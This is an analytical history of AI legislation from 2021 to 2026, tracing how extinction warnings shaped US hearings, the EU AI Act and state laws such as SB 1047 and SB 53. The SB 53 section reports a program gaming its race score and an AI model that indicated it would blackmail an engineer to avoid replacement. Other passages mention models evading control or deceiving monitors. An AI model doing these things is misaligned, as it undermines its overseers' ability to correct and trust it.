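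Negotiators were discussing general-purpose models before ChatGPT made them famous. In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute asked legislators to cover these models. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed an article that would have relieved developers of duties unless they gave a model an intended purpose within the law's scope. The governments had moved towards regulation by 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when they agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses, with the details left to a later act of the Commission. Their text still had no separate category for catastrophic risk.

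## Extinction warnings and the first rules for general-purpose AI, 2023–2024

By early 2023, ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. Politicians could try a general-purpose model themselves, and within months scientists and company heads warned them that its successors might cause human extinction. President Obama's advisers had set that possibility aside in 2016 because they thought it was decades away.

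### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They listed loss of control of civilisation as a risk alongside propaganda and the automation of jobs. They also wanted new regulators, audits, tracking of large computing resources, and liability for harm.

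On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war and said reducing it should be "a global priority". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

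The pause letter was a complete frame in Entman's sense. It described a problem, blamed a race between laboratories, condemned leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" and proposed a remedy. The extinction statement contained only a problem and two comparisons. This probably made it easier for company heads to sign, and it left governments to choose the remedy. The comparisons also grouped AI with dangers that governments handle through security agencies, public health bodies and treaties rather than consumer law.

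### Hearings in Washington

Two weeks before the extinction statement, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023) opens with the chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, playing a clone of his own voice. The clone read remarks written by ChatGPT against the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and growing inequality, all familiar complaints about social media.

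Altman told the senators that government intervention would be "critical" and suggested a new agency to license the most capable models (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but added that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear. Blumenthal had recast a warning about human extinction as one about unemployment, a more familiar risk, without mentioning innovation.

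IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress for "precision regulation" (Fortune, 2023), meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. British ministers had already drawn this distinction, and the French, German and Italian governments drew it in November 2023. Like the AI Act's original risk tiers, such rules can miss misalignment, which arises before any customer has chosen a use for the model.

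In July the subcommittee heard from Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell asked how people could forever keep power over entities that would become more powerful than them. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised the members and witnesses for a substantive discussion of existential risk. Blumenthal's office began its summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, with election security.

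Some senators proposed strict rules. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wanted a federal agency to license and audit advanced models. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Their list fits a security frame because it describes what an attacker might do with a model. It omits the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

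In the Congress that ended in January 2023, members had concentrated on harms from data, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Lenhart (2023), in *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI*, noticed that they were now also addressing speculative risks. Some bills proposed clear prohibitions, for example on funding autonomous nuclear weapons. Others proposed councils, commissions, reports and task forces, or ordered agencies to prepare for bioweapons developed with AI. Most of these measures would have placed little burden on a company training a model, as the selection explanation predicts. However, a commission is also a normal first step for legislators who do not yet understand a subject.

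### Schumer's North Star

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation Framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. "Innovation must be our North Star," he said. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* summarises his four goals as security, accountability, democratic foundations and explainability. For Schumer, security included protection from "bad actors" and workforce disruption. Explainability, or finding out how a system reaches its conclusions, could help detect misalignment, but he did not present it as a defence against loss of control.

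Schumer and three Senate colleagues held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts in autumn 2023, including one on alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Their May 2024 road map, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. According to Roll Call, the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk once, in a note that some participants in a forum were worried about severe harm and others were more optimistic. The senators then referred the subject to the ordinary committees.

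The senators had invited the experts, heard their warnings and then written a document about investment, which is better evidence for the influence of the innovation frame than anything from the May hearing. But Roll Call offers another possible explanation. Parts of the industry, including IBM, told Congress that the fears were exaggerated, and senators who believed this would have given the risk little space whatever they thought of innovation.

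### One hundred and fifty bills

*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). The team used software to sort the bills by their language, then checked the labels with an OpenAI model.

| Main subject of the bill | Bills | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible and ethical AI | 71 | 47% |
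| National security | 24 | 16% |
| Antitrust | 5 | 3% |
| Copyright | 4 | 3% |

The other categories were safety, industrial policy, the public interest, labour, international collaboration and elections. None of the ten categories separates catastrophic risk from other dangers, so the analysis does not report a share for it. A bill on bioweapons could count as national security or safety, and a bill on misalignment could count as safety or responsible AI. Schiff's keywords for Congress's earlier messages had the same limitation.

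Congress enacted none of the 150 bills, and only 17 got out of committee. Carvão and colleagues interviewed members of Congress and their staff, who often described regulation as a trade-off between innovation and safety. One staff member said that every policymaker's first objective should be to give the United States the most advanced and fastest-developing AI industry. Others gave reasons unrelated to this frame, saying that bills seldom pass against the wishes of major industry groups, that party leaders controlled most AI policy, and that Congress preferred to wait for a crisis. The 118th Congress also enacted only about 3 per cent of all legislation introduced, compared with 7 per cent in each of the previous two, so most of these bills would have failed even without an innovation frame.

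President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 needed no new legislation because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence. It required developers to report training runs and safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any existing model had used. The order defined the models of concern partly by what they might be able to do, including help people make weapons of mass destruction and evade human control through deception. Loss of control was therefore covered by an American policy with binding duties, but the legal basis was a security law. In a poll cited by Carvão and colleagues, 78 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported the order, so public opposition does not explain why Congress did not follow with legislation.

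### Britain changes course

At the start of 2023, British ministers were framing AI policy unusually clearly as a matter of innovation. In a 2022 policy paper, they had told regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In a March 2023 white paper, they promised to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and declined to make rules for foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. They wrote that such rules could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. They also announced £100 million for a taskforce to develop Britain's own capabilities in these models.

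*From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk at a meeting with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could host an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also redirected the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead it.

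The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They warned of deliberate misuse and of misalignment, which the declaration described as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so the declaration contained both the protection and innovation frames. It imposed no duties on any company.

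Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models. In a speech shortly before the summit, he said of the developers that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". But he also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand. The institute therefore depended on companies' willingness to let it test their models.

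*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the British shift to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing supports this account, because the same party and prime minister held office throughout, and Britain's weak growth gave them the same reasons to court technology firms in November as in March. The exclusion explanation also predicts this sequence, in which catastrophic risk entered policy only after the frame changed.

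But other things besides the framing changed in those months. OpenAI released GPT-4, and Sunak was looking for a world role for Britain. Some of the people who brought him the new description of the problem also ran the companies he might have regulated. Cheung treats the ability to set the digital agenda as a form of power in itself, which seems to explain the episode better than treating ideas and interests as separate, competing causes.

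The new frame also changed institutions and diplomacy much more than law. In February 2024, British ministers predicted that every country would eventually want binding rules for highly capable models, but said that existing regulators were sufficient for now. The selection explanation predicts measures of this kind, such as an institute with no power to stop a model's release. However, the government had not drafted and then withdrawn a stronger duty, so the British record cannot show that concern for innovation removed one.

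### Europe's fight over foundation models

The European Union already had a bill, the AI Act, when the extinction warnings came. On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Commission had ignored general-purpose models in its 2021 proposal, and the member states had left most of the details for later, but Parliament's version placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models.

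Parliament would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing a model. This list did not include loss of control. Developers would also have had to test the model, document the remaining risks and register the model in an EU database. Models would have needed "appropriate levels" of several qualities, including "corrigibility". Alignment researchers use this word to mean that a system lets people correct it or switch it off, but Parliament did not define it, and legislators may have meant only that errors should be fixable.

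OpenAI had been lobbying on the Act since 2022. Time magazine reported in June 2023, citing documents obtained under freedom of information rules, that the company had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the remark. His position in Brussels can be reconciled with his request for licensing in Washington, because a licence for a few exceptionally capable models would not have covered GPT-3. The Act did not class OpenAI's models as high-risk by default, but other companies and some governments had also wanted this, so the documents do not show that OpenAI's lobbying was decisive.

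At the end of June, more than 150 executives from European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Heineken, signed a letter warning that the Parliament's text would harm Europe's competitiveness without dealing with the challenges ahead. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped organise the letter. He was by then advising Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring to build foundation models.

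Representatives of the Parliament, the member states and the Commission had to negotiate the final text in private talks called a trilogue. By October they were moving towards tiered rules, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models of any size. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha.

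Like Montgomery and the British ministers, the three governments argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology. Their short joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The day before the report, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, who returned within a week. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the affair as proof that Europe could not rely on voluntary promises from visionary leaders.

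The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

| Text | Models covered | Main duties | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states, December 2022 | General-purpose systems that others might put to high-risk uses | Some of the high-risk requirements, with details to follow | Only through human oversight of high-risk uses |
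| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Reduce foreseeable risks, test, document, register | Absent from the list of risks, but models should be corrigible |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation models | Codes of conduct and published descriptions | No binding duty |
| Final Act, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk" | Documentation and copyright duties for all; evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for the top tier | In an explanatory recital |

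### What the compromise requires

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

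The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that only a handful of models met this threshold when negotiators proposed it. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach warrant it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

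The Act defines systemic risk by a model's effects on the European market, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention loss of control, but Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, does. It repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", attributes the concern to "international approaches", and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. It also lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation.

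A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. A developer must therefore address loss of control only to the extent that it counts as a systemic risk under the Act's articles, and the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. But the repeated phrase is unusually direct evidence that non-binding wording agreed at a summit entered the Act within months.

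The exclusion explanation fits this case poorly. Negotiators argued about innovation for months, yet the final text covers catastrophic risk more extensively than any earlier version. The selection explanation fits better, since the Act requires no licence or prior approval, and its heaviest duties apply to very few companies. But the three governments used the innovation argument to oppose any binding duties, and they lost, even though they represented the EU's three largest economies. President Macron complained days after the deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

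Narrowing the rules may have drawn more attention to catastrophic risks. Parliament could justify duties for every foundation model by pointing to ordinary harms such as discrimination, which small models can also cause. Once negotiators limited the strictest duties to the largest models, they needed to justify them with dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

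Mistral's role partly supports an explanation based on interests. The start-up had access to a government that wanted a national champion, and that government came close to removing the rules. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the Parliament complained that the argument for European independence had served an American company. However, neither company had enough influence to defeat the Parliament.

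### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Industry groups argued that extinction warnings would lead to too much regulation, while other critics feared that regulators would focus on the wrong risks. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made a similar case in *Scientific American*. These critics argued that speculation about future systems diverts attention from biased software, disinformation and exploitation, and that it suits technology companies because it concerns products they have not yet built.

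Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, writes that regulators should not sidestep harms to shared social life, which are "messier and more mundane" than extinction. Contributors to an essay published by the European University Institute similarly complain that frontier abilities and safety testing "took up much of the oxygen" at the Bletchley summit. They would rather have asked who controls AI development and decides its direction.

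*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out, step by step, the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and disputes the links between the steps. In one version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper replies that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that more investment need not reduce attention to present harms. In another version, the talk gives technology executives a leading role in policy. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but doubts that extinction talk made them prominent. The philosopher Huw Price, answering *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar*, defends attention to the risk on different grounds. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before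 anyone can safely ignore it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

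People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such warnings distract people from immediate harms, as critics charge, these readers should also have become less concerned about those harms. The table gives the differences between their ratings of immediate harms and the ratings of people who had read nothing. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

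| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
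| Their likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the larger June experiment. Across all groups in June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

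Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or lost jobs. However, their participants came from an online panel, and reading five headlines is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. A more basic limit is that the experiments measured public concern. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons has less time for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

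The legislative record offers only rough clues about that. Lenhart found that members of Congress reintroduced their earlier bills alongside new ones on speculative risks, and nearly half of the 150 bills that Carvão and colleagues examined were mainly about responsible and ethical AI. In the last European talks, negotiators provisionally settled the rules for general-purpose models on the first night and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. British spending supports the critics more. Ministers had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 they announced £10 million to help prepare existing regulators, who handle discrimination and unsafe products, for AI. But ministers had set aside the larger sum before they turned to safety, so the regulators might have received no more without the extinction warnings.

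## State laws on frontier models in the United States, 2024–2026

Congress enacted none of the 150 AI bills that Carvão and colleagues examined, but state legislatures could act without it. California's mattered most because most of the leading AI developers are based there. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. That same month he signed other AI bills on deepfakes, performers' likenesses, privacy and training data. SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk, can therefore be compared with bills on more familiar harms that the same legislature and governor approved in the same session.

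### What SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing in June, describes the bill at its strongest. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. That was roughly ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence. Wiener wanted to prevent four "critical harms":

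- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony for a human
- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that specified tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an independent auditor. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. After release, the developer would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident, including a model acting in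 ways a user had not requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

Although the bill never mentioned misalignment, its felony clause, shutdown duty and incident-reporting rules would all have applied to a misaligned system. The committee's staff understood this and opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". This was not an obvious subject for a consumer protection committee, which took it up because outside groups had helped put it into a bill. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the non-profit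 that had published the 2023 extinction statement.

### Stronger in June, weaker in August

In June the committee strengthened the bill. It made audits compulsory and removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers self-certify a model as harmless. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to make this judgement before training the model, when they could not yet test it. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing, but responded by applying the full set of duties to every covered developer. Staff also narrowed an exception for harms that people could easily cause without the model. They wrote that the original wording might have applied to a stabbing spree by a robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife.

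Wiener weakened SB 1047 in August after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes and gives reasons for many of them. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he had an interest in presenting the changes as sensible, but his account is unusually specific.

| Provision | Change in August 2024 | Reason Calvin gives |
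|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk | Concerns about premature enforcement |
| Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Removed, with its main tasks passing to an existing agency | Worries about "excessive institutional overhead" |
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | Developers cannot foresee every harm |
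| Small-scale adaptation of existing models | No duties below $10 million of computing | Protection for open-source developers |
| Description of specific tests | Due before release instead of before training | Testing is a process of trial and error |

The selection explanation predicts changes of this kind, but some of the August amendments made the bill stricter. They would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and allowed penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Although Wiener had made the bill cheaper to comply with, a late text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the state could have stopped a release.

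### Supporters, opponents and their arguments

The committee's June analysis lists 39 supporters and 19 opponents. Many supporters were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and MIT AI Alignment, or small technology firms, and one was a large public-service union. The opponents were trade associations. Some represented technology companies, while others had little to do with AI, such as a land title association, a fuel retailers' group and an association of firms that put up road barriers. No major AI developer was listed under its own name. After the August amendments, OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

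The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of associations, objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". It also said developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models, and that the resulting costs would discourage innovation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies and disadvantage new ones.

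Supporters also used the language of innovation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that without rules a disaster could derail AI's "enormous potential to improve our world". Another coalition promised that California would remain a leader in AI. Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" in a statement from his office and said that "innovation and safety can go hand in hand".

The legislature found the case for the bill persuasive. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 votes in favour in the 80-member Assembly. The bill's passage is strong evidence against the exclusion explanation, because both sides argued about innovation for months and a bill that openly addressed catastrophe still reached the governor's desk.

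### One veto and seventeen signatures

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, but he objected to the bill's method. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and warned against curtailing "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

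Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said he had signed 17 in 30 days, most of them about deepfakes and digital likenesses. Two protect living and dead performers from digital replicas made without proper consent. Another, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information. AB 1008 made clear that California's privacy law covers personal information held in AI systems.

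These laws had identifiable claimants, such as actors and novelists, as the earlier copyright and privacy disputes did, whereas SB 1047 had none. This difference might explain the veto, but the bills also differed in what they asked of companies. A training-data summary costs far less than a lost product launch, and none of the signed laws let the state stop the release of a frontier model. The two explanations would be easier to separate if Newsom had vetoed a mild law on catastrophic risk or signed a demanding law on a familiar harm. The 2024 session offers only a hint in AB 2930, which would have imposed more demanding duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its subject was familiar and its victims were identifiable, but it stalled in the Senate that August and never reached Newsom.

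Opposition was also stronger than usual. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that SB 1047 alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House. Their views may have influenced Newsom, but his veto message does not mention them.

### SB 53 and the move from liability to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to write a report on frontier models. In June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

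The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. Every three months by default, they must send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

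SB 53 does not set a safety standard. A developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a framework, misleading the public about it or breaking its own commitments, but not for writing a weak framework and following it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and to release only models that were safe enough. In the text of SB 53 published by the Emerging Technology Observatory (*California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature says it wants more transparency but acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

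Legislators softened even this bill before it passed, making a series of cuts that the committee attributes to a wish "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although Newsom's experts had advised against thresholds based on a company's size. For a company just above the new threshold, the maximum penalty for a violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a $100 million model could have brought a $10 million penalty.

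Loss of control became more explicit in SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one possible cause. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight inside the company. The staff analysis illustrates the problem with two examples: a boat-racing program that scored points by driving in circles and catching fire instead of finishing the race, and an Anthropic model that, when told in an experiment that it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail an engineer.

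The selection explanation predicts both the milder duties and the explicit mention of loss of control, although one of the late cuts weakened that mention. Loss of control is now a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required reports of autonomous behaviour that merely raised the risk of a critical harm. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They may therefore not have to report a model that escapes without deceiving or hurting anyone.

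### Why Newsom signed the second bill

SB 53, which Newsom signed, differs from SB 1047, which he vetoed, mainly in having no release ban, audits or liability provisions. His objection to size thresholds cannot explain the different outcomes, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for an even smaller group of companies. SB 53 also applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, which was his other complaint about SB 1047's scope.

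Wiener promoted both SB 1047 and SB 53 as compatible with innovation, in almost the same words. He wrote of SB 53 that California had a responsibility to "support that innovation while putting in place commonsense guardrails". The Office of the Governor of California said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law would help the state "both boost innovation and protect public safety". SB 1047 failed despite similar framing, so SB 53's milder duties better explain its success.

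Industry opposition had weakened but not disappeared. The committee lists five opponents of SB 53 and four groups that would oppose it unless legislators amended it, compared with 19 opponents and two such groups for SB 1047. Anthropic now fully supported the bill, telling legislators that it would formalise what it and other leading developers already did and keep them from disclosing less in order to compete. More than 50 organisations supported the bill, including children's and parents' groups that had not been on the list for SB 1047. But Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest technology companies spent millions on a late campaign against it. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 anyway, so these companies' strength was probably not decisive.

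The remaining opponents argued that SB 53 protected people too little and burdened companies too much. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that it failed to deal with "very real risks" from small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Newsom had combined the same two arguments in his veto message, so a simple count of statements about innovation and protection would misrepresent both their position and his.

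Events between the two bills may also explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025. In 2024 he could point to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on safety guidance, and he wrote that a California-only law might be justified "absent federal action by Congress". By September 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and Congress had considered blocking state AI laws. Newsom also had the expert report he had requested. These changes made a state law easier to defend, but they do not explain why legislators kept removing the costliest provisions.

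### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Like SB 1047, this version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

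Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the state's House passed it unanimously and that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

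| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
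| Which harms count as catastrophic | Mass casualties from weapons, mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or a model's own crimes, and comparable harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Close to California's definition | Probably similar, since legislators modelled the act on the other two |
| Is loss of control named? | Not in those words, but the bill covered autonomous crimes | Yes, as a model's evading its developer's or user's control | Yes, following California's wording | Probably, for the same reason |
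| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, audits, incident reports and no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent audits |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training the model, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

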